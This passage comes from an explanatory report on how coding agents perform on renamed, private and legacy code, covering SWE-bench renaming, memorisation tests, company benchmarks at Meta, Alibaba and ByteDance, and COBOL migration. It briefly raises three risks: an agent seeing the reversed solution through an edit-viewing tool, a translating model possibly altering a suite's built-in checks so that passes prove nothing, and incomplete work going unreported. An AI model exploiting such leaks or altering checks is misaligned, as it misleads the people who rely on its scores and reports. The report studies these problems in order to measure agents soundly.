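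Memorisation explains some of the loss. When Le and colleagues gave the programs new inputs, models sometimes answered with the correct output for the old inputs. Llama 4 Maverick did this on nine competition programs with the original names, five with lookalike names and three with misleading names. Familiar names seem to have prompted it to recall a stored answer. The numbers are small, but the test isolates memorisation well, because a model that had only misread the code would be unlikely to produce the old output.

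Some harmless-looking changes to code don't test familiarity. *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?* (2025) altered short programs in several ways. Standardising variable names raised GPT-4o mini's score by 9.7 points but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's by 8.5. "Unfolding" constants (writing a value as a longer expression) lowered the scores of all eight models listed, by 8 to 32 points. But unfolding also gives the model more arithmetic to do, so the drop is weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar code. All these models are old, and an agent would run the program rather than work out the result itself.

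### Renaming when the agent can explore

The strongest evidence on agents comes from the experiment behind the Django example, in which Chen and colleagues disguised the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. To rename the code, they split each name into words and replaced every word consistently, so `QuerySet` became `LedgerSuite` and "Query" became "Ledger" in other names too. They left names from Python and outside libraries unchanged. The invented names also appeared in the bug report and in the output of the agent's commands.

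They tested this change and three others separately, with three versions of each task per change. The table shows the difference in resolve rate in percentage points.

| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve rate before any change | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Reworded bug report | 0.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Renamed files, classes and functions | −7.4 | −6.4 | −6.0 |
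| Reordered code within files | −1.6 | −3.4 | −0.8 |
| Rewrote the code near the fix | −1.2 | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| All four changes | −8.4 | −11.2 | −6.0 |

The agents depended most on names and hardly at all on the exact wording of the bug report. But comparing renaming with reordering and rewriting code is not quite fair. Renaming affected the whole repository, whereas Chen and colleagues reordered and rewrote code only in the places that the human fix touched, to save computing time. An agent's performance might fall further in a codebase with an unusual layout throughout than it did in these experiments.

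With all four changes, more than 80% of the agents' additional actions were spent exploring the code, and fewer than a fifth editing and testing. DeepSeek-V4-Flash often explored by running small pieces of code, while GPT-5.4-mini mostly searched and read. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took about 100 actions per task, up from 46, and lost about 8% of its original successes. GPT-5.4-mini took about 20, up from 11, and lost 24%. Chen and colleagues conclude that exploring more protects an agent against unfamiliar names. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models differ in other ways too. But it fits the results of a second test, in which the agents answered 144 questions about three other repositories. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 43% more actions and its score fell by half a point out of 100, while GPT-5.4-mini took 18% more and its score fell by 4.6 points.

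Renaming removes memorised answers but also makes the code harder to read. Memorisation is probably the main cause of these drops, because disguising the code did not reduce GPT-5.4-mini's successes on tasks newer than the model. The largest drop in the study, 14.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also points to memorisation, because Chen and colleagues ran that model only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leaked answers.

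These experiments could overstate or understate the difficulty of private code. An invented name such as `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting in a part of Django that has nothing to do with it, so it probably causes more trouble than an accurate name in a private codebase. But the renamed code still has Django's structure and good tests, and comes with a clear bug report. All four models are also well behind the best current ones. A stronger agent may lose less from renaming because it explores better, or more if it has memorised more of Django.

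### Tests of what models remember

Another way to measure memorisation is to test a model without showing it the code. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from 2024 and 2025 a bug report and the name of the project, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In equally popular projects outside the benchmark, the best models scored 53% according to the paper's text, or 56% according to its chart. Some bug reports mention the file, but after the researchers removed reports that contained file paths or import statements, o3 still scored 70% on the benchmark and 47% outside it.

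They also collected newer bug reports from the benchmark's own projects to help separate memory of a task from knowledge of a project. In the paper's chart, the ten models averaged 67% on SWE-bench Verified, 50% on the newer reports and 50% on the outside projects. On those figures, knowing a benchmark project such as Django gave models no advantage over knowing other famous projects, and the extra 17 points came from having seen the particular tasks. The paper's text gives a higher range for the newer reports, 50% to 68%, which would allow a larger role for project knowledge. But the outside projects were famous too, so none of these tests shows how much worse a model would guess in a codebase it had never seen.

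In a stricter test, Liang and colleagues showed models only the lines just before each change in the human fix and asked them to continue. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed passage exactly on 31.6% of tasks, and o3-mini on 11.7%. Some of these matches may be guesses, because many fixes are only a line or two long. Chance matches mattered less when models had to rewrite whole missing functions, because the researchers could compare different sets of tasks. They measured the share of five-token sequences in the model's version that also appeared in the real one (a token is a word or part of a word). For Claude Opus 4, the overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 18.2% on newer tasks from the same projects.

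A model that remembers which file to change might have found it in two searches anyway, so recall doesn't prove that the model needed its memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's researchers had judged almost impossible, which comes closer to measuring the benefit of memory. If memory accounts for all 31, it added 6.2 percentage points to the model's score on the 500 tasks. That is close to the drop caused by renaming in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, although the models differ and some of the 31 may have been lucky guesses.

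A less reliable method is to tell the model to ignore its internal knowledge. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) found that accuracy on questions about repositories dropped substantially with this instruction. Some of the answers had been near copies of public Stack Overflow posts, so the models clearly drew partly on memory. But a model cannot switch off particular memories, and the instruction may also discourage it from using general programming knowledge that it would need in any codebase.

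### New libraries and changed versions

Testing a model on a library newer than itself rules out memorisation without making the code strange. The two libraries in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues first came out in 2024 and kept changing through 2025 and 2026, and many of the tasks required combining several functions. DeepSeek-V3 failed most of the tasks on one library even with full documentation. Neither the loss of memorised knowledge nor missing documentation can explain that result. It is the clearest sign in these experiments that a model had trouble understanding what it read, but the model was old and couldn't run its code.

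An agent's memory of a library can also mislead it. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to use a library after researchers had changed 5, 10 or all 19 of its main names. For each name in 52 trials, the researchers recorded whether the agent used the new name, fell back on the old one, mixed the two or invented a third. When many names had changed, the agents often wrote code that failed to import, which is a detectable failure. A company's private fork (altered copy) of a public library can be more dangerous. If a function keeps its public name but behaves differently, an agent that relies on memory will write code that runs but does the wrong thing.

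Upgrading a library creates a similar conflict between what the agent learned in training and what is installed. *BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) includes 178 such tasks from 120 public repositories. The code in each repository was written for an old version of a library, but the new version is installed, so the agent has to find and repair everything that the upgrade broke. GPT-5.4 at extra-high effort, in the Codex harness, resolved 44.4% of these tasks. The benchmark also has 72 tasks from scientific software, in fields such as quantum physics and molecular dynamics. Three experts had to agree that each problem was complex and specific to its field. The same agent resolved 41.7% of the scientific tasks.

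Neither score shows how much unfamiliarity lowers performance, since there is no matching set of tasks without the upgrade or the science. But with the same model and harness, Chen, Meng and colleagues also tried a prompt that encouraged the agent to search the web, and blocked pages that would reveal the answer. The agent then searched about 2.8 times as often. Its score on the scientific tasks rose by 19.4 points to 61.1%, while its score on the upgrades rose by only 4.2 points to 48.6%. Much of the difficulty of the scientific tasks therefore came from missing information that the agent could look up. A web search would not find a company's own rules, so the agent would need access to internal documents. Even then it may need prompting to read them, since the agent in this experiment could search from the start but did so much less until the prompt encouraged it.

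Searching also introduced errors. In one upgrade task, an agent looked up material about a newer version of Django than the repository supported, then applied a pattern that didn't work with the project's older way of running tests. Agents would be especially likely to make this mistake in private codebases that stay on old versions for years, because most of what they remember or find online may describe a different version.

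In larger migrations, agents often finish almost everything. *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) has 20 tasks, each moving a whole repository to a different technology. Agents scored 31.4 on replacing build tools but only 5.6 on rewriting the code in another language. Among the 340 runs in which the agent actually migrated the code, 58% passed at least 99% of the fixed checks on the program's behaviour, but only 26% passed all of them. A migration is a much bigger change than a renaming and affects everything at once, so unfamiliar code alone can't explain the scores. But a migration can look finished when a few behaviours have changed, and a company with less thorough checks might not notice.

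### Strange programming languages

Experiments with rare languages show most clearly how much tools matter. Sharma and Chopra asked five models to solve programming problems in these languages, with each language's documentation provided. GPT-5.4 at extra-high effort solved 2.5% of the problems in Brainfuck, a language with only eight commands. Three worked examples didn't help. Its score rose to 6.2% when it was shown the results of running its program and could try again, up to five times.

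In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, the same model worked as an agent on the same 80 problems. It could keep files between problems, run code without limit and submit up to three answers per problem, and it solved 98.8%. It usually wrote Python that generated the Brainfuck code and kept track of details that are easy to get wrong by hand. When the researchers banned this method, the agent solved 29 of the 80 problems (36%). Tools therefore helped a lot even under the ban, and generating code from Python accounted for most of the rest of the improvement.

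Tools helped weaker agents much less. The six agents' average scores across four strange languages ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%, although their developers had reported scores between 73.0% and 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified. Kimi K2.5, which came last, had scored 76.8% on that benchmark. Public scores could therefore be of very little help to a company choosing an agent for code in its own language.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems on its own and still only 12 with written instructions for generating the code from Python. With a small library of working helper functions, which contained no solutions, it solved 64, so its difficulty was in building those tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 couldn't make much use of the same library, improving only from 4 problems to 7, and unlimited test runs didn't help it much either.

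The rarity of a language doesn't explain how well agents did in these experiments. Sharma and Chopra counted 2,028 public repositories labelled as Brainfuck, 125 for Whitespace and 11 for Shakespeare, a language in which programs look like plays. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6, working as an agent, solved 15% of the problems in Brainfuck, 100% in Whitespace and 70% in Shakespeare. Brainfuck is hard because its programs are long and fragile, and it would still be hard if models had seen far more of it.

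A company's internal language is usually easier to read than Brainfuck, because its designers wanted people to use it, but it can be harder for an agent in other ways. The strange languages in the benchmark came with complete documentation, problems short enough to state in a few lines, and a program that ran the code immediately. An internal language may have outdated documentation and tests that take an hour. Writing a Python program to generate the code, which worked so well in the benchmark, would also be hard to do at a company. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand, which failed, and then a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes, which passed. The benchmark only had to run that code, but at a company someone would also have to review and maintain it.

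## Benchmarks built inside companies

Meta, Alibaba and ByteDance have each built benchmarks from work that their own developers gave to coding agents. At Meta, the best model resolved 58.2% of 132 mostly small requests. At Alibaba, the best model met most of the requirements in 43 large feature requests but fully delivered only 6 of the features. These tasks are closer to everyday company work than those in SWE-Bench Pro, whose task descriptions include much of what a developer would leave unsaid. But a score on private tasks alone doesn't show how much better the same agent would do on public code.

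### Why an old monorepo is hard to recreate

Benchmark builders can check out an old commit of a public project, install the tool versions in use at the time, and run the tests.

This doesn't work in Meta's monorepo because of what Jha and colleagues call the "time travel" problem. Developers and agents there rely on services outside the repository, such as code search, that index only the newest code. An agent working on code from March would get search results from June, including files that did not exist in March. The build system and type checkers use precomputed indexes of the whole repository. These expire within days or weeks, and current tools may be unable to rebuild them for old code. Logs of past test failures also disappear quickly, and company policy may forbid running outdated code near live services.

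Meta's solution is to take today's code and remove one change from it. Suppose a developer added a discount rule in March and thousands of other changes followed. The benchmark reverses only the discount change, so the agent works on current code, with current tools, in which the rule is missing. Reversing a change fails if later changes edited the same lines, which becomes more likely with time. Meta therefore periodically replaces old tasks with new ones, which can also be more recent than the models' training data. But a rise in scores from one version to the next could mean only that the new tasks are easier.

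Removing a change can also leak the answer. If the harness has a tool that shows local edits, the agent may see the removal, which is the solution in reverse.

### From a developer's message to a task

Meta's pipeline, REAP (Relevance and Execution-Audited Pipeline), starts from the logs of an AI coding assistant that its developers use. The logs record which AI-written code a developer accepted and kept in the change that entered the monorepo, so REAP can pair the developer's exact words with the resulting change. It drops changes that came from several conversations, because each conversation would contain only part of the request. Jha and colleagues used REAP to build the Harvest benchmark, for which they also kept only conversations in which the developer sent a single message.

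The next step removes requests that mention the finished change by number, such as "address the CI failure on diff D123", because an agent could look up that number and read the solution. It also removes software-generated templates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorts the remaining requests into 17 types and discards those that tests can't judge, such as requests to explain code. It agreed with the joint verdict of two human annotators on 87 of 100 sampled requests.

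REAP then uses a service in the build system to predict which existing tests a change is likely to affect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads these tests and drops those with no real connection to the changed code. REAP then runs the remaining tests on the code without the change to find the ones that fail. An earlier version ran all the candidate tests once each, before any filtering by Claude. Some failed only because a machine ran out of memory or time, and REAP counted them as fail-to-pass tests. When the researchers scored agents, these tests passed even if the agent had changed nothing, which inflated the scores. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro shows that such screening is still needed when humans write the task descriptions.

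Filtering tens of thousands of changes left 132 tasks. Hack is the most common language, followed by Python, C++ and Kotlin. The median task requires changing 39 lines in two files and has one fail-to-pass test. Refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and new features are more common than bug fixes. Developers often mention internal tools by name, or earlier changes by number, without explaining them.

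### What the Harvest scores measure

Five models attempted each task three times. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 58.2%, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came within about a point. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were clearly behind, and the lowest score was 42.9%. With 132 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the results don't establish an order among the top three. All five models are now well behind the best ones, but the top three still resolved more than half of these requests in code that no outsider had seen, much of it in a language that few other companies use.

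Some of those successes may be wrong changes that passed a narrow test. *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (2025) tested an agent with access to Google's internal tools, giving it 20 attempts at each bug in a set from the company's bug tracker. The agent produced at least one plausible patch for 73% of the bugs reported by automated systems, but manual inspection found a patch equivalent to the real fix for only 43%. For bugs reported by people, the figures were 25.6% and 17.9%. The difference at Meta is probably smaller, because the Google agent was much weaker than current ones and 20 attempts give a wrong patch many chances to pass.

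Meta also compared two harnesses. The advanced one had about three times as many tools as the basic one, including tools for navigating code and finding errors, and it did better throughout. Searches made up 31% of Claude Opus 4.6's tool calls in the basic harness and 13% in the advanced one.

Context files written by Meta's developers raised the resolve rate in the basic harness by 6.4 percentage points, or about eight tasks. The files described specialised commands, such as ones that run only the relevant tests, and fewer runs hit the step limit (4 instead of 7). However, runs took about 32% longer. In the advanced harness, the same files did not help and may have done slight harm. Jha and colleagues think this is because the harness's tools already supplied what the files described. If so, the benefit of a context file depends on what the agent can already find out for itself. Other experiments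 test this more directly.

Harvest probably leaves out much of the hardest work. Every task comes from a session in which a developer accepted AI-written code after a single message and the resulting change passed review. Sessions in which the assistant failed and the developer gave up therefore produced no tasks. REAP also discards vague requests and those without a stable test. Removing dead code is common work in old codebases but rarely makes a failing test pass, so many of those tasks drop out too. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining tasks are likely to be cleaner and better specified than Meta's requests in general.

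Restricting a task to one message leaves out any requirements the developer adds or changes later. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, built tasks from longer records of developers, some of them at ByteDance, working with agents. In 87.6% of these tasks, the developer had added or changed requirements after the first message.

The best model still failed about 42% of the time, which is surprising because an AI assistant had already contributed to an accepted solution for every task. Developers may have corrected the assistant's code by hand before submitting it. The tests may also check for details that the request didn't specify. In addition, the tested agent can't see edits that the developer had made locally but not yet saved to the monorepo. Meta plans to restore these edits in future versions.

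### Large feature requests at Alibaba

Features at Alibaba often begin with a product requirements document, which sets out business rules, technical limits and acceptance conditions. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) introduces PACE-Bench, which is built from 43 of these documents. The median accepted change has 1,465 lines in 15 files, so the tasks are far larger than Meta's.

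In 32 of the 43 cases, the developer had clarified the request during the original agent session. The researchers merged these clarifications into one final document, so a tested agent starts with information that the original agent received only during its session. They then drew up acceptance points, each describing one thing that the feature must do. One automated pass listed the document's requirements without access to the code, and another listed what the accepted change did without access to the document. The researchers compared the two lists to remove incidental edits. Business experts revised or removed 56 of the proposed points, and the final set has 750, or about 17 per task.

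PACE-Bench doesn't run tests to score a change. A mechanical check first looks for clear violations, such as a required interface that is missing. The evaluator then follows the calls between functions to collect the relevant code, and Claude Opus 4.8 judges each point as Covered, Partial or Missing. The score for a task is

$$S = 100\,\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\phi(y_i)}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $y_i$ is the verdict on point $i$, and $\phi$ is 1 for Covered, 0.5 for Partial and 0 for Missing. The weight $w_i$ depends on how important the point is to the business and how directly the evaluator can check it, and not on how much code it needs.

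A task counts as completely delivered if $S$ is at least 95 and no point is Missing. In a task with 20 equally weighted points, either two Partial verdicts or one Missing verdict would give a score of 95, but the task would count as completely delivered only in the first case.

The table shows the eight main models in the same harness, OpenHands.

| Model | Average score | Complete deliveries (of 43) |
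|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.1 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 68.8 | 4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 66.7 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 63.1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.7 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.0 | 4 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 52.1 | 1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol delivered six tasks completely, or 14.0% of the total. Because the benchmark has so few tasks, the true rate could be from about 7% to 27%. An agent can easily have a high average score but a low delivery rate when a task has many requirements. For example, an agent with a 90% chance of meeting each of 17 independent requirements would meet all of them only 17% of the time.

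The standard is strict, but the changes developers accepted usually meet it. Those changes scored 98.35 on average, and 14 of the 750 points were not fully covered. Even if each of the 14 belonged to a different task, 29 of the 43 accepted changes would count as complete. The comparison somewhat favours the accepted changes, because the researchers used them to write the points and a developer could correct the agent during the original session.

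### Where the missing credit went

Agents did worse when they had to infer more of what the document required. Liu and colleagues grouped the tasks by the share of acceptance points that the document implied but did not state. The eight models averaged 75.0 on tasks where this share was below a quarter, 61.6 where it was between a quarter and a half, and 56.8 where it was above half.

This fits the idea that unwritten requirements make up much of the difficulty of private code, but the evidence is weaker than the gap suggests. The researchers examined twelve features of the tasks, and after they corrected for that many comparisons, the link between inferred requirements and scores was no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.076). They also derived some of the implied points partly from the accepted change, which the agents never saw. Low scores on those points may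 therefore reflect missing information rather than poor reading of the document.

Size mattered much less. The numbers of changed lines, changed files, acceptance points and words in the document all had correlations with the score between −0.06 and 0.08, though 43 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. On their public tasks, Lu and colleagues found that agents succeeded less often on larger changes (a correlation of −0.42 within repositories). The two findings are compatible because they counted only complete successes, and a larger feature gives an agent more chances to miss something even if it meets the same share of the requirements.

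Incomplete implementation and missing integration together accounted for 72.0% of the lost credit. Suppose the document asks for a coupon page. An agent that builds the page but leaves out the rule for expired coupons has an incomplete implementation. If it writes all the code but never connects the page to the application's menu, the integration is missing. An unlinked page produces no error, so this failure can go unnoticed unless the agent's work report mentions it or someone looks for the page.

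More checking by the agent did not lead to better results. In OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol ran a successful check after its last edit on 5 of the 43 tasks. In OpenAI's Codex harness, it did so on 16, but it delivered the same number of complete features and its average score was 76.8, slightly lower than in OpenHands. The projects' existing checks may not have covered the new requirements. Prepared notes about the repository did not help much either. On 28 tasks, three kinds of notes changed Qwen3.7-Max's average score by between −1.5 and +0.7 points.

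### Checking the evaluator and improving the harness

These results depend on a language model evaluator's judgments of the code, so Liu and colleagues had three technical annotators review all 750 of its verdicts on Qwen3.7-Max's changes. The annotators agreed with 95.2% of the verdicts and never found a Covered point that should have been Missing, or the reverse. But they saw the evaluator's verdicts and evidence while they worked, which probably made them more likely to agree.

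Tests with deliberately useless changes are more convincing. Empty changes and unrelated edits scored 0, and changes with the expected names but no working code scored 4 out of 100. The evaluator was also fairly consistent. When it judged the same changes three times, the standard deviation of a task's score was 2.4 points on average, compared with 8.8 points when the agent did the task three times.

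The evaluator never runs the code, so it could accept a change that looks correct but crashes when run. Such mistakes would make the true rate of complete delivery lower than 14.0%.

Alibaba's engineers also used the benchmark to improve their own harness. In one case, an agent failed to connect a feature because the harness had filled the context window with nearby files before reaching the application's entry point. The engineers changed the harness to supply business knowledge during planning and technical details during coding, within the same limit on text. Over three releases with Claude Opus 4.5, the average score rose from 59.4 to 63.0, but each release delivered only one complete feature. The gain may not carry over to other work, because the engineers used the same 43 tasks both to find problems and measure progress.

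On Alibaba's coding platform, the average time to deliver a requirement fell from 30.4 to 14.0 days between February and August, while the harness was changing. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much the harness contributed to the improvement.

### The missing public comparison

A private score depends heavily on the kind of work in the benchmark. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a company that mixes different kinds of work into one private score recreates the ambiguity of a public leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher on Harvest (58.2%) than on the public set of SWE-Bench Pro (51.9%), but Harvest's tasks are smaller, and Meta selected them from work on which an AI assistant had already succeeded. The higher score therefore does not show that private code made the work easier. Measuring the effect of private code would require a matched set of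 public tasks, which neither Harvest nor PACE-Bench has.

In work at ByteDance, Lu and colleagues applied a method called SessionFarmer to both public and private records of developers working with agents. SessionFarmer groups conversations and code changes that served the same goal, even across several sessions, and writes one task description from each group. It then writes tests and checks that they reject versions of the solution with one requirement deliberately broken. A separate agent also attempts the task, which can reveal tests that are too strict or too lenient. The public set, CropChat, has 242 tasks from 61 repositories. The private set, CropEnterprise, has 56 tasks from one TypeScript repository at ByteDance.

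A change passes only if it satisfies the tests and a language model's review of its clarity, design and fit with the repository. In the Codex harness, GPT-5.6 Terra passed 26.4% of attempts on the public set and 20.8% on the private set. Its pass rate fell from 26.0% to 17.3% in the Pi harness and from 25.2% to 15.5% in OpenCode. The margin of error on each of these falls is about 10 points, so none clearly differs from zero.

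The two sets also differ in ways that could widen or narrow the gap. ByteDance's repository has 473,000 lines of code, while the median public one has about 22,000. The private task descriptions are shorter (a median of 203 words instead of 348), which may leave more for the agent to work out. But the private tasks have fewer tests (a median of 5 instead of 11) and somewhat smaller solutions, which should make them easier to pass.

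The quality review rejected 12.6% of the private changes that had passed the tests, but only 2.1% of the public ones. This could mean agents have particular trouble with a company's own conventions, which functional tests rarely check. But the private figure comes from 13 rejected changes, 10 of them from OpenCode, so the gap may be due more to that harness than to private code.

Low scores on both sets are also partly due to the tests. In a check of 30 public tasks whose tests SessionFarmer had revised, the revised tests still rejected 34% of GPT-5.6 Terra's correct solutions. If the private tests are stricter or more lenient than these, the gap between public and private scores will change without any change in the agent's ability.

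The largest comparison of this kind, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026), tests how well agents review code rather than write it. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, collected changes that had introduced bugs and asked agents to review them. An agent succeeded if the known bug appeared among its five most important comments. The researchers used the same method to build 1,000 tasks from 98 public repositories and 800 from two private monorepos. Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs in the public tasks. The four models tested performed up to 25.5% worse on the private tasks.

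A reviewer could spot 46.1% of the public bugs from the changed lines alone, but only 22.8% of the private ones. Finding the others required knowing the project, reading other files or running the program. Adjusting for this difference explained only 20% of the gap. Unfamiliar code could account for much of the rest, but so could other differences between the bugs, or the models' memory of public projects whose later fixes have been online for years.

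## Tests and case studies on legacy systems

Recent models translate most standard COBOL test programs correctly, but agents reproduce much less of the original behavior when they migrate large parts of an old business system. In one industrial case study, Claude Code reproduced 92% of the rules and database operations in simple features but only 47% in complex ones. Nearly all the failures were omissions, which often don't cause a crash. Running the old and new systems on the same data and comparing the results is the most direct way to find these omissions. It also reveals one-cent differences in arithmetic that ordinary tests can miss.

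### What sets a legacy system apart

COBOL dates from 1959 and still runs core systems in banks, insurers and governments. A COBOL program defines the exact layout of its data. A field declared as `PIC 9(7)V99` holds seven digits before the decimal point and two after it. A field declared as `PIC X(20)` always holds 20 characters, with spaces added after shorter text. Programs share these layouts through copybooks, files that the compiler inserts into each program. If an agent makes a customer number one digit longer in a copybook, existing data files no longer match the layout, and a program may read every later field from the wrong position.

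IBM describes a real application with 233 programs and 742 copybooks, in which 30 programs call the same date routine. An agent that changes the routine has to find all 30. Kalohia, in *Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements*, attributes the difficulty of recovering business rules to logic scattered across interdependent programs and data definitions. Often the rules are not documented outside the code.

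Much of this software runs as batch jobs, in which a program processes a whole file, often overnight, and passes its output to the next program. Scripts in a separate job control language set the order of the programs and name their files, so an agent that has only the COBOL source can't tell which files a program will read. In *COBOL-Coder*, Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked three COBOL developers what they would need from a model in real work. One requirement was that a failed job can resume from a checkpoint. A payroll job that restarts from the beginning might pay some people twice.

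Differences in platform formats also cause errors. IBM mainframes usually store text in an encoding called EBCDIC, which sorts letters before digits, while most other computers sort digits first. A report that depends on sort order can therefore change when a program moves off the mainframe, even if every line of the translation looks right, and there may be no tests to reveal the change. *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (Mistral, 2026) describes a 40,000-line Fortran 77 simulator of underground reservoirs that had no test suite and no central documentation.

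Models have also trained on little COBOL. Dau and colleagues searched GitHub and, after removing duplicates and repairing faulty files, were left with 31,492 programs that compiled, totaling about 38 million tokens. StarCoder2, an open coding model, trained on at least 3.3 trillion tokens of code, about 86,000 times as much.

Private COBOL seems harder for models than public COBOL, at least when they answer questions about it. In *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026), several models scored over 98% on multiple-choice questions about public Medicare software, while scores on IBM's internal code ranged from 73% to 90%, though the internal questions may have been harder. An agent changing real code has no answer options to choose from, and removing them from the Medicare questions made a bigger difference than the switch to internal code. Without them, Gemini 2.5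 Pro, now an old model, fell from 98.4% to 62.3%.

### Programs that do not compile and programs that give wrong output

The best-known test of writing COBOL is COBOLEval, which the company Bloop made by converting 146 short problems from HumanEval, a Python benchmark. *Evaluating LLMs on COBOL* explains that COBOL has no variable-length text or lists, so Bloop set a maximum length of 100 for both. The problems have no copybooks, batch jobs or business rules, so COBOLEval tests knowledge of the language and very little else about legacy work.

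Dau and colleagues used it to test general models and models with special COBOL training. They report how many programs compiled and how many passed every test, and the table below separates programs that didn't compile from those that compiled but failed a test. The numbers after some model names give the size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Did not compile | Compiled but failed a test | Correct |
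|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.2% | 25.4% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4 | 75.9% | 8.4% | 15.8% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 80.8% | 15.1% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 87.7% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| Mainframer 7B (specialised) | 30.8% | 63.0% | 6.2% |
| Mainframer 13B (specialised) | 37.8% | 50.6% | 11.6% |
| COBOL-Coder 7B (specialised) | 26.2% | 29.1% | 44.7% |
| COBOL-Coder 14B (specialised) | 26.1% | 24.6% | 49.3% |

A compiler catches all the failures in the first column but none of those in the second. Programs written by Mainframer, Bloop's own model, compiled far more often than GPT-4o's but were correct less often, so a team that checked only whether the code compiled would have chosen the less accurate model. Among programs that compiled, 91% of the smaller Mainframer's were wrong, compared with 61% of GPT-4o's.

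COBOL-Coder improved on both counts. It is a version of Qwen2.5-Coder trained further on public COBOL, question-and-answer pairs from textbooks and websites, and Java programs that GPT-4o had translated into COBOL. The training data included a translation only if it compiled and still resembled the original after being translated back into Java. The larger COBOL-Coder solved three times as many problems as GPT-4o, which had written much of its training data. This suggests that many of GPT-4o's failures came from breaking COBOL's rules rather than from the difficulty of the problems. An agent with a compiler can correct some of those mistakes as it works, so the scores probably understate what GPT-4o could do in a good harness. On COBOLCodeBench, a set of 46 tasks closer to business work, the larger COBOL-Coder solved two and GPT-4o solved none.

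Reading COBOL is much easier for general models than writing it. On 143 small programs, GPT-4o translated COBOL to Java correctly 85.3% of the time, but Java to COBOL only 2.2% of the time. Most companies want to move away from COBOL, so translation to Java matters more to them. The 85.3% figure is probably too high for real systems, because the researchers built the COBOL programs from short Python problems, with help from language models.

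Whole projects show the same gap between compiling and working. In *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), the agents' code built in at least 95% of migrations but passed only 30% to 48% of the tests.

### Fixed and model-directed workflows

A company translating thousands of programs has to decide how much of the process the model should control. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) compared two workflows with the same models, prompts, tools and programs. In one, software applied, validated and tested the model's code in a fixed order. In the other, the model chose which tool to use next, when to retry and when to stop.

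The programs came from the NIST COBOL85 suite, a public test suite for checking whether a compiler follows the COBOL standard. The selected programs average about 1,200 lines. Each workflow translated every program several times, and an attempt succeeded if the translated program ran without errors and passed all its tests.

| Model | Success, fixed | Success, model-directed | Outputs correct, fixed | Outputs correct, model-directed |
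|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.2% | 91.8% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 91.0% | 93.7% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 87.2% | 90.6% | 96.1% | 95.8% |

The fixed workflow got more individual outputs right, and its worst runs were better, but only by a point or less in each case. The model-directed workflow produced a fully correct program 1.6 to 3.4 points more often. The workflows differed more in cost. For programs that process sequential files, a successful translation cost over $140 with the model-directed workflow and about $40 with the fixed one. At those prices, a company could run the fixed workflow three times for less than one model-directed run, though retrying only helps if its tests detect the failures.

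Success rates around 90% are far above what the older models achieved on COBOLEval, but the suite is public and the models may have trained on it. It also leaves out job control scripts, databases and the transaction software that mainframes depend on. A more basic problem is that the test counts don't match. In the module on arithmetic and control flow, the original programs passed 4,352 of 4,369 tests, and the Python versions from the fixed workflow passed 4,390 of 4,407. A faithful translation shouldn't add 38 tests. The NIST programs contain their own checks, so the model may have changed the checks while translating the code. If it did, a pass doesn't prove that the two versions agree. Lwin also works at Astrio, the company that publishes the translation software.

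### A one-cent error over two million accounts

Suppose a bank calculates interest with this COBOL statement, where `INTEREST` has two decimal places:

```cobol
COMPUTE INTEREST = BALANCE * INT-RATE
```

With a balance of 1,234.56 and a rate of 0.0375, the exact result is 46.296. COBOL drops the digits that don't fit, so it stores 46.29. It would round to 46.30 only if the programmer had added the word `ROUNDED` after `INTEREST`. A translator who thinks of money as something to round might write this in Python:

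```python
interest = (balance * rate).quantize(CENT, ROUND_HALF_UP)
```

This code stores 46.30. The last word should be `ROUND_DOWN` to match the old system. The mistake causes no error message, and the Python version looks more carefully written than the original.

To see how often the two versions disagree, write the balance as $n$ cents. The interest in cents is

$$0.0375\,n = \frac{3n}{80},$$

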